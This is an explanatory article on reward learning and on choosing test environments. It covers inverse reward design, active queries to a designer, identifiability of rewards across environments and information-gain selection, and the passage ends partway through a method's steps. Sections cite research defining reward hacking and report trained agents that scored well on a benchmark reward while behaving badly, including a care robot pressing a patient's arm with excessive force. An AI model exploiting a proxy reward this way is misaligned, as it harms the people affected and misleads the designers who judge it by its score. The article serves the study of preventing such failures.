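# Choosing test environments when learning a reward function

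## Why does a reward function that works in one environment fail in another?

A reward function is a rule that scores the behaviour of an artificial agent, such as a robot or a driving program. The agent's software searches for the behaviour with the highest score, either by planning with a model of the world or by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through repeated trials. A person either writes the rule or gives examples and answers from which a learning program estimates it. In both cases the person works with a limited set of situations, and the agent later meets others. A rule that produced safe driving on every road the engineers tried can produce a collision on a new one.

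Researchers have developed methods to expose such failures before the agent is deployed by choosing the situation in which to question the person next. Some methods choose the situation where the person's answer should be most informative, some choose by how hard a situation looks or how badly the agent is likely to do in it, and the simplest choose at random. These methods are based on the same explanation of why a reward fails to carry over, which requires a few definitions.

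### Environments, features and regret

In this literature, an environment consists of the possible states, the actions available to the agent, and the dynamics, which are how each action changes the state. It does not include a reward function. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through an environment. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, such as how far a car strayed from its target speed.

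A simulated driving task from He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, makes these ideas concrete. A car on a three-lane highway has to merge into the leftmost lane. Two other vehicles travel at constant speed and two traffic cones stand on the road. Moving a vehicle or a cone to a different starting position gives a different environment. He and Dragan score the car's driving on six features: speed, steering and acceleration effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to cones, and any distance driven beyond the road's edge. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features φ(ξ):

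R(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

The weights w determine how the car trades off its objectives. It drives cautiously if the weight on keeping its distance from other vehicles is large, and aggressively if the weight on the target lane is large.

He and Dragan assume that some set of weights, here written v, produces the behaviour people want in every environment, both those available during design and those the car meets afterwards. This is the true reward. The designer, the person who writes and revises the reward, can usually recognise good driving but cannot state v. What she writes is a proxy reward with weights w, which may match the true reward only in some environments. Regret measures the damage. If ξ(w) is the trajectory the car takes under weights w, then in a given environment

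regret = R(ξ(v); v) − R(ξ(w); v)

Both trajectories are scored with the true reward, so regret is the true reward lost by acting on the proxy. Some environments offer much more reward than others, so He and Dragan use relative regret, which is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst true reward obtainable in each environment.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a proxy can have zero regret on one road and a large regret on another. Suppose only two features matter. The lane feature rises as the car gets into the target lane. The car feature is zero when other vehicles are far away and falls below zero as they come near. The weight on the lane feature is 1. The true weight on the car feature is 4, but the designer wrote 1.

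| Road | Manoeuvre | Lane feature | Car feature | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Merge now | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Open road | Wait | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Narrow gap | Merge now | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Narrow gap | Wait | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On the open road, the proxy and the true reward both rank merging above waiting, so the car merges and regret is zero. At the narrow gap, the car still merges because the proxy gives merging 0.5 and waiting 0.3, and it loses 0.7 of true reward. The designer could not have found this error by testing on the open road, because the car merges there for any weight below 10 on the car feature. At the narrow gap, the car switches to waiting once the weight exceeds about 1.7.

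### Writing a reward by trial and error

Designers rarely write a reward function once and leave it. He and Dragan describe a loop in which the designer picks some environments that look representative and tunes the reward weights until the car drives well in all of them. When further testing turns up an environment where the car misbehaves, she adds it to her set, revises the weights to work on the enlarged set, and keeps testing. The loop may continue after deployment, when the failures happen on real roads.

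*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a designer who stops revising a reward function too soon. Alice wants a program to buy flights for her. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but the program's correct choice gives her no reason to notice. On the next set of flights, it buys a cheap overnight ticket. Mindermann and colleagues write that trial and error guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment, which here is the set of flights Alice was using when she wrote the reward.

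Language models now run much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 published systems. In most of them, a language model writes reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, the Eureka system proposed eight rewards, and the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Later rounds bring smaller improvements, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the revisions mostly adjust the weights.

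Automation makes the loop faster, but the loop still corrects only what its feedback measures. Two of the paper's authors watched the trained agents on a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 learned agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, and these agents failed in the environments they were trained in rather than in new ones. Still, it suggests that a good score at the end of any such loop may show only that the agent does well on what the designer looked at.

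A designer cannot practically check a reward function by hand in every environment. In He and Dragan's merging task, only the starting positions of two vehicles and two cones vary, yet rounding those positions to a grid still leaves about 274,000 development environments, the ones available while the designer works on the reward. The deployment set, the environments the car meets afterwards, has another 91,000, in which the other vehicles start within a narrower band around the car. The planner produces about 158 trajectories a second in batches, so it could cover the whole development set in half an hour. But at ten seconds a trajectory, one person would need some 760 hours, or 19 working weeks, to judge the results, and would have to start again after each change to the weights. A program could do the judging only if someone had already written down what counts as good driving, which is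 the problem the designer is trying to solve.

A designer also can't tell from how an environment looks whether a reward function will fail there. One of the environments that made He and Dragan's car crash was a road with only two other vehicles on it. Real driving adds conditions that no one varied. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, give the example of a reward that engineers wrote in clear weather, which may not generalise to other conditions.

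A nearly right proxy reward can still fail, and whether it does depends on the environment. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares rewards by how they rank policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A policy's value under a reward is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that A has the higher value under one reward and B has the higher value under the other. Switching policies can then raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom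 is not hackable, because leaving out one room never reverses a ranking. If the house has a second kitchen, however, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning two kitchens. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policy set is broad enough, as the set of all randomised policies is, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Finite sets of policies do allow other unhackable pairs, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a single possible reversal makes a proxy hackable even if no actual agent would switch to the worse policy.

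Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what worries a designer. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions visited by a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving. Reward hacking then means that an agent optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. It still leaves the same gap, however. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the proxy may differ from the true reward without limit on states and actions the reference policy never visits.

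### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a literal definition of it. On this view, the reward is informative only about the environment the designer wrote it for. The paper compares this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, an agent that knows which environment the designer had in mind can infer which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one.

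To answer, the agent needs a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the design environment M, with "good" measured by the true reward:

P(w | v, M) ∝ exp( β · R(ξ(w); v) )

The probability that a designer with true weights v writes the proxy w grows exponentially with the true reward of the behaviour that w produces in M, or with the average true reward if the agent's behaviour is partly random. The rationality factor β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0, she writes every proxy with equal probability, so her choice gives no information about v. As β grows, she comes closer to always writing a proxy that produces the best available behaviour.

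Bayes' rule turns the model around. Starting from a prior P(v), the agent's probabilities before it sees the proxy, it arrives at a belief over the true weights:

P(v | w, M) ∝ P(v) · exp( β · R(ξ(w); v) ) / Z(v)

Z(v) sums the exponential term over every proxy the designer could have written, so that the probabilities of her choices sum to one. This step takes the most computation because each possible proxy poses its own planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z(v) from a random sample of proxies or sum over trajectories instead of proxies. The second method can be read as the agent working out how it would behave under the proxy in the design environment, then learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

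In the merging example, how much the agent learns from a designer's reward depends on the road she writes it for. Suppose the weight on the car feature is either 1 or 4, equally likely at the start, and β is 5. On the open road, both weights make the car merge, so the designer is equally likely to write either one whatever she truly wants, and the agent's belief stays at 50–50. At the narrow gap, a weight of 1 makes the car merge and a weight of 4 makes it wait. If the true weight is 4, she writes 4 with probability 0.97. If the true weight is 1, waiting lowers the true reward by only 0.2, so she still writes 4 with probability 0.27. When the agent sees a 4, it therefore raises its probability that the true weight is 4 from 50% to about 78%.

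Several reward functions can induce the same optimal policy (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so good behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify the reward function behind it.

### Lava, and the limits of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a map of square cells on which a robot moves one cell at a time. The robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and stay out of lava. The designer writes the reward function for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava.

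In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. The lava feature is zero along every trajectory on the design map, so the lava weight has no effect there. A true lava weight of −100 and one of +100 therefore make the designer's proxy equally probable, and the belief about lava stays at its prior, however carefully the designer tuned the other weights. The proxy still includes a lava weight, but its value is arbitrary, so a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through lava on a new map.

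A robot that is uncertain about the reward weights can still act unsafely. If it maximises the average reward under its belief, it behaves as if the average weights were the true ones, so its uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. With a prior that treats positive and negative lava weights alike, the average lava weight is zero and the robot plans as if lava were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning instead. They draw a sample of weights from the belief and choose the trajectory whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so a route through lava has a very low worst-case score and the robot goes around.

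This planner worked better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took it once for the whole trajectory, probably because different sampled weights could then be the worst for different kinds of terrain. It also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only by comparison. Adding a constant to the features leaves ordinary planning unchanged but can reverse a worst-case choice. In the trials, the best reference was the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced on the design map.

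The cautious robot stepped on lava less often than the robot that followed the proxy literally. In one variant, two sensors agreed on every cell of the design map but disagreed about lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot handled this by heading for a target on which both sensors agreed. Results were similar in a harder version, where the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per cell, and the designer's reward was a linear formula fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target. When the designer instead scored the output of a terrain classifier, every method did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

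These experiments establish the mechanism but show little about human designers, because the experimenters supplied the proxy rewards themselves. They drew the proxies at random in the simplest versions and set them by hand in the harder ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave studies with people, and models of designers who make systematic errors, to future work.

Caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes. The robot avoids anything whose reward it is uncertain about, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The merging car would have a similar problem. Suppose the designer wrote her reward for the open road, where any car-feature weight between 0 and 10 is consistent with what she wrote. The car then comes to a medium gap, where merging has a lane feature of 0.9 and a car feature of −0.2, and waiting has 0.4 and −0.1. Under the true weight of 4, merging is slightly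 better, scoring 0.1 against 0.0. But the cautious car compares the worst cases, which for both manoeuvres occur at a weight near 10, where merging scores about −1.1 and waiting about −0.6. So the car waits, and it will wait at every medium gap, because waiting gives it no evidence about the weight and its belief never changes.

More computation on the same proxy reward would not help. Mindermann and colleagues point out that people who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would also struggle to say whether she would take a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one. Only Alice knows which she prefers, and she could write a reward that picked the $7 flight without expressing that preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be follow-up queries to the designer, chosen using the current belief about the true reward. One option is to ask for a new proxy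 in an environment chosen because the rewards that are still plausible would lead to different behaviour there.

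## What can a learner ask, and why does changing the environment help?

A learner that is still uncertain about the true reward can ask the designer more questions. Each question, or query, takes a form, such as a request for a demonstration, and concerns a particular environment. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), most research on choosing queries has kept the environment fixed and looked for the most useful query within it.

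### Questions within one environment

A person can answer by demonstrating the task. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from such demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator, called the expert, acts nearly optimally for it. Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009 that the learner choose the states in which it asks for demonstrations. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the main aim of this line of work as finding out what the expert would do in states where the learner cannot yet predict this. For example, the learner might place the merging car beside a truck and ask the designer to drive on from there.

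Some people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The learner can give them an easier task by showing them two trajectories and asking which is better. Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia published a method of this kind in 2017 and tested it on simulated driving. Mindermann and colleagues explain that the method can search the space of possible trajectories instead of picking from recorded ones. It uses gradient-based optimisation to change the pair in small steps and make the comparison more useful.

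A comparison can be informative in an environment where a written reward is not. On the open road of the earlier example, the learner could not tell from the designer's proxy whether the true weight on the car feature is 1 or 4. Suppose the learner instead asks her to choose between two inferior manoeuvres on that road. In one, the car merges but passes needlessly close to another vehicle (lane feature 0.9, car feature −0.3). In the other, it waits (lane feature 0.4, car feature −0.05). If the true weight is 4, the close pass scores −0.3 and waiting scores 0.2. If it is 1, the close pass scores 0.6 and waiting scores 0.35. Under the same exponential model of the designer, with β = 5, she prefers waiting with probability 0.92 if the true weight is 4 and 0.22 if it is 1. If she picks waiting, the learner raises its probability that the true weight is 4 from 50% to 81%.

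### Active inverse reward design

Mindermann and colleagues apply this idea to reward functions. Their method, active inverse reward design, shows the designer a small set of candidate rewards. She picks the one that leads to the behaviour she likes most, even if none leads to the best behaviour available.

In the flight example, the learner already knows that Alice dislikes layovers but not how she feels about overnight flights. It asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads the program to a $6 overnight flight, the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the $7 flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight shows she minds flying overnight more than paying $2 more.

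After each answer, the learner updates its belief as in plain inverse reward design, except that the sum Z(v) covers only the few rewards offered, so computing it takes far less planning.

The learner chooses the query with the largest expected information gain, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. If Q is the set of rewards on offer and w is her choice, then

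gain(Q) = H[ w | Q ] − E[ H[ w | Q, v ] ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every answer is equally likely. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about which reward the designer will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true weights v, averaged over its belief about v. Subtracting the second term favors queries that the designer can answer confidently but the learner can't predict. Without it, the learner could choose queries where the designer finds two options nearly equal and answers almost at random, which makes her answer hard to predict but teaches the learner little.

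Mindermann and colleagues designed two forms of query. One, the discrete query, lists a few complete reward functions. Finding the best five in a pool of 100 by brute force would mean scoring about 75 million sets. The learner instead builds the set greedily, adding whichever reward raises the gain most, which takes a few hundred evaluations. A small pool works nearly as well as a large one because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The learner plans for every reward in the pool in advance, so the designer doesn't have to wait for planning.

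Two complete rewards may differ in so many weights that a person struggles to compare them. A feature query therefore fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the remaining one to three, perhaps by moving a slider and watching the behaviour change. The learner chooses which weights to leave free and what values to give the others. This takes more computation, up to a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

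Mindermann and colleagues ran tests on two simulated tasks. In the shopping task, the program picks one of 100 flights, each with 20 random features. In the navigation task, a robot moves through a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, which are either "hot" (worth approaching) or "cold" (worth avoiding). The learner asked 20 queries in one training environment. They then measured regret in 100 random test environments, where the agent planned using the average reward under its belief.

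Small queries did better than plain inverse reward design even when the learner chose them at random. Large queries had lower regret at first, but after as few as five queries, small ones had lower regret than letting a designer choose from the full set of rewards. This may be because early answers mostly settle what the best behaviour is, while later progress depends on comparing inferior ones. Active selection clearly beat random selection, and its advantage grew with more queries, probably because a random query rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains. Greedy search did as well as a search over 10,000 random queries. For feature queries, choosing the free weights and tuning the fixed ones both helped, though choosing the free weights alone gave good results.

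In one test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, but the queries offered only weighted sums of features. A learner that allowed for interactions still inferred the reward well, while one that assumed a weighted sum became confident but wrong, with low entropy and high regret. Falling uncertainty is therefore evidence of learning only if the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers.

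A program simulated Alice's answers to all of these queries with β = 0.5, and the learner assumed the same value, so its model of her was exactly right. The learner could not learn the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, as lava was missing from the design map in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest choosing environments as a remedy.

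### One reward for all environments, or one for each

A designer with several environments can work in two ways. In the joint mode, she looks for a single set of weights that produces good behaviour in all of them. In the independent mode, she takes the environments one at a time and writes a separate proxy for each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* proposes the independent mode, and combines the proxies by treating each as evidence about the same true weights:

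P(v | w₁…w_N, M₁…M_N) ∝ P(v) · P(w₁ | v, M₁) · … · P(w_N | v, M_N)

Each factor is the inverse reward design model for one environment. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer's choice in one environment depends on what she wants and on that environment, not on what she wrote in the others. The robot then plans with the average weights.

In the joint mode, a change that fixes one environment can break another, so designers often have to retune environments that already worked. The independent mode is easier because it avoids this problem.

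The researchers recruited people online to test this. Thirty participants set reward weights with sliders for five gridworld maps, once in each mode. Sixty others did the same for a simulated seven-jointed robot arm that had to move past a person, a vase and a table. The participants saw the trajectory that a hidden true reward produced and tried to reproduce it. Averaged over both studies, the independent mode took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret on environments the participants had not seen, and participants rated its ease of use 84.6% higher.

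Part of this gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the joint mode, treating the single proxy as if the designer had chosen it separately in every environment. This lowered the joint mode's regret on the gridworld maps, but the independent mode still did significantly better. The result on the robot arm was the same.

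In follow-up gridworld studies with five types of terrain, the independent mode was better than the joint mode when each map contained three or four types, and about equal when each contained two or all five. When every map contains every feature, the designer has to balance all the weights each time, as in the joint mode. The researchers also varied the number of maps from three to nine. Regret was lower in the independent mode with every number of maps, but the independent mode was significantly faster only with five.

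Another follow-up suggests that environments where a reward is quicker to write tend to reveal less about the right reward. The feasible set of an environment is the set of weights that produce the desired trajectory there. On the open road, for instance, any car-feature weight between 0 and 10 works. Participants finished faster on maps with large feasible sets, but maps with small feasible sets led to lower regret later, because few wrong rewards produce the desired trajectory on them. The independent mode's advantage in regret was also no longer significant on maps with small feasible sets.

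All of these participants could see the right answer on the screen, but a real designer has to work out what good behaviour looks like, which may be harder in some environments than in others.

### What one environment never reveals

More data from the same environment can't always replace a second environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a maze with three goal squares and several squares of lava. The expert walks to the nearest goal and avoids the lava. Even a thousand demonstrations in that maze would all lead to the same goal, so the learner would never find out about the other two. When the learner moved the walls between demonstrations, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes.

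Villin and colleagues describe two sources of this kind of ambiguity. The first is states that the agent cannot reach. Their rewards do not affect what the expert does, so no number of demonstrations reveals them. The merging car cannot reach other road layouts, for example, because no manoeuvre moves a traffic cone. Starting the car on a road with the cone elsewhere makes those states reachable.

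The second source is potential shaping, which affects even states the expert visits often. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left towards a charging dock or right towards an empty room, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. One reward function gives 10 for being at the dock. Another gives 9 for turning left and nothing for the dock. Turning left is worth 9 under both, so a learner watching the robot can't tell which reward it has. If someone moves the dock to the room on the right, the robot turns right under the first reward and still turns left under the second.

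The general rule is that one can pay a reward early and take it back later without changing the best behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom this leaves. They assume an expert who earns a small bonus for varying her actions. She then takes every action with some probability, and better ones more often:

π(a|s) = exp( ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) / λ )

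Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ is the size of the bonus. V(s) is the total reward, including bonuses, that she can expect from s onwards. Q(s,a) is the total if she takes action a first, which is the immediate reward r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where γ is the discount factor and T(s′|s,a) is the probability of arriving in state s′. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V there is exactly one reward that fits the expert's behaviour. Observing her perfectly says nothing about V, so one unknown number remains for every state. In a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries, the expert's policy provides 300 independent numbers, and 100 stay open.

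### What a second environment adds

Suppose the same expert, with the same reward, acts in a second environment where the actions have different consequences. The formula must now give the same r(s,a) in both:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions, so the grid gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine both value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. The expert's behaviour can't reveal that constant, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what she does.

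Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing when the equations do this, but the condition is hard to check in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test that a computer can run. The equations are written as a matrix built from the dynamics and discount factors alone. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the rank of that matrix, its number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states, which is 199 for the grid.

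Modest differences between experts can be enough to satisfy the condition. Rolland and colleagues tested two pairs of experts in a 100-state gridworld where an expert sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. In one pair, the experts slipped with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. In the other, they had different discount factors. Both pairs satisfied the condition, and in both cases the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

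Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to fully recover the reward when the state includes an exogenous variable. This is a part of the state, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the agent does. Intuitively, a bonus that depends only on the weather can't affect the behavior of an agent that has no influence over the weather. The other vehicles in He and Dragan's merging task would count as exogenous too, since they drive at constant speed whatever the agent does.

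This is less damaging than it sounds, because a wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour. Rolland and colleagues derive another rank condition for when every reward consistent with the observed experts also produces optimal behaviour in a new environment. It holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a gridworld where wind pushed the robot one square further in a random direction, the recovered reward was still wrong after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, but it produced the right behaviour under a wind pattern none of them had faced.

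Restricting the form of the reward also helps. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave a system of rank 552, but full recovery needed 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the enlarged system reached its full rank of 803 and they recovered the reward exactly. A weighted sum of known features, such as He and Dragan's six driving features, is therefore more likely to be recoverable than a reward that may take any value in any state.

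The theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's behaviour in every state, the dynamics, and the size of the bonus λ. Small errors matter because a tiny change in a matrix can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin that grows with the error in the estimated dynamics. Real people don't follow the model exactly, although the results also hold for a wider family of bonuses.

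A finite collection of environments also limits what the learner can achieve. Villin and colleagues split the error in a new environment into a part that shrinks as the learner collects demonstrations and a part that remains however many it collects. The remaining part comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

### Waiting for surprises or choosing the task

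In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. Representational ambiguity is harmless, because it comes from different ways of writing what is in effect the same reward, and no experiment removes it. The harmful kind, experimental ambiguity, comes from the environments in which the learner has watched the expert, and they showed that a suitable choice of environments eliminates it.

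In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) then asked how many demonstrations this takes. In their setup, a person and an agent face a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parallel parking. The person adds an unknown reward θ, the same in every task, for things like not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The agent proposes a way of acting. If its total reward falls more than ε below the best possible, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour.

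When the agent cannot choose its tasks, it keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward θ and acts on the reward c at the centre. Let x be the vector that describes the agent's behaviour and x* the one that describes the person's. The agent chose x because it scores at least as well as x* under c, but the demonstration shows that x* scores better under θ, so (θ − c) · (x* − x) > 0. Therefore θ lies in one half of the ellipsoid, and the agent discards the other half and fits a new ellipsoid around what is left.

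With d unknown weights, each surprise multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a reduction of at least about 7% for six weights. The shrinking has to stop eventually, because a surprise requires a loss greater than ε and so never rules out rewards very close to θ. Amin and colleagues conclude that the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. This does not guarantee that the agent learns θ, because if the same task keeps coming up, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

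When the agent may choose the tasks, it can find θ itself to within ε after on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. Amin and colleagues prove this with a task in which the person can stay in her current state or move to a reference state with reward zero. The agent adds a known bonus for staying. If she stays, the unknown reward plus the bonus is at least zero, and if she leaves, it is at most zero. The agent chooses each bonus to test the midpoint of the remaining range of possible rewards, so each demonstration halves that range. The search runs for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them to within 0.01.

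The proof assumes that the person always acts optimally and that the agent can construct any task. Choosing the task carefully matters more as the agent gets closer to the answer. After five demonstrations, binary search has narrowed the range of possible rewards for each state to 1/32 of its original width. A bonus drawn at random from the original range would fall inside the remaining range only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the agent could have predicted the person's choice without asking.

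## How does a learner pick the environment that would tell it most?

Amin, Jiang and Singh's agent could find the true reward by binary search because it could construct any task and the person never made a mistake. A learner that has to choose from a fixed set of environments, with a designer who sometimes errs, needs another method. It can predict the answers the designer might give in each environment, work out how much each answer would narrow its belief about the true reward, and pick the environment where it expects the belief to narrow most.

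### Entropy and information gain

Entropy expresses uncertainty as a number. If a learner gives the possible values of an unknown quantity the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely values have an entropy of 1 bit. If one value has probability 0.95 and the other 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits. It falls to zero when the learner is certain.

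Information gain is the expected fall in entropy. Let v be the true reward weights and a the answer the designer would give in environment M. Then

gain(M) = H[ v ] − E[ H[ v | a ] ]

H[v] is the entropy of the current belief, and E averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is. A single answer can make the learner less certain, but the expected entropy after an answer is never higher than H[v].

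A second formula, H[a] − E[H[a | v]], gives the same number, and Mindermann and colleagues use it to score their sets of candidate rewards. It is often easier to compute because there are usually fewer possible answers than possible weights.

A small example with invented numbers has four environments. In each, the car can pass or hold back, and holding back has a true reward of 0.

- Environment A is an empty road. Passing is worth 2, whatever the true weights, because there is nothing for the car to come close to.
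- Environment B is dense traffic with one feasible path, so every reward produces the same behaviour.
- In environment C, passing takes the car near another vehicle and is worth 2 minus the closeness weight. The learner thinks this weight is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so passing is worth +1 or −1.
- In environment D, the car would pass between two traffic cones. The learner thinks this is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise.

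The designer answers by writing a reward that makes the car either pass or hold back. Under the exponential model with β = 2, the probability that she writes one that makes it pass is 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), where g is the true value of passing. This probability is 0.98 for g = 2, 0.88 for g = 1, 0.12 for g = −1, and almost 0 for g = −20.

| Environment | Worth of passing | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if v were known | Gain (bits) |
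|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | no choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 or −1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| D | +1 or −20 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In C, the learner expects her to choose passing with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.5, so its uncertainty about her answer is one bit. If it knew the closeness weight, it could predict her answer with 88% accuracy, and its uncertainty would be −0.88 log₂ 0.88 − 0.12 log₂ 0.12 = 0.53 bits. Her answer is therefore expected to give the learner 0.47 bits of information about the weight.

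In D, the probability that she chooses passing is 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.84, which has an entropy of 0.64 bits. Knowing v would leave 0.53 bits of uncertainty in the 95% of cases where passing is worth +1 and none in the rest, for an average of 0.50 bits. The gain is 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14 bits.

The learner therefore asks about C. Her answer in B would be the same under any true reward, even though the traffic makes B look like a harder test. In A, the learner is slightly uncertain about her answer because she might make a mistake, but a mistake is equally likely under every set of weights, so seeing one would not help the learner infer the weights.

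Environment D has a low gain because the learner is already fairly sure about the cones and the designer's answer is noisy. If she holds the car back, the probability that passing is worth −20 rises only from 5% to 31%, since a designer who wanted the car to pass would still hold it back 12% of the time. The entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.89 bits, so this answer leaves the learner less certain. Information gain also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If the bad outcome in D were worth −5 instead of −20, the gain would still be 0.14 bits.

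The subtraction in the second formula matters in practice. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule by Kweon and colleagues that selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The test gridworld contained a "jail" square that the robot could not leave. Every action there is equally useless, so the expert acts at random, which makes her actions as hard to predict as possible. The rule selected the jail every time, and the learner learned nothing from the demonstrations.

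### Assisted reward design

He and Dragan built a learner that uses information gain to help someone design a reward. It treats the design process as a decision problem in which it proposes an environment and then observes the proxy reward the designer writes in response. Ideally, the learner would choose the environments that lead to the highest true reward after deployment, but it can't compute that reward without access to the deployment set. He and Dragan therefore have it try to identify the true weights, since a car that knew them would have zero regret anywhere.

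One round of the method goes as follows.

1. The designer writes a proxy reward, either for the newest environment alone or for all the environments so far.
2. The learner updates its belief. It represents the belief by 500 particles, which are sampled sets of reward weights. It scores each particle by how probable the designer's proxy would be if those weights were the true ones, then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the scores.
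3. The learner draws 64 candidate environments at random from the development set.
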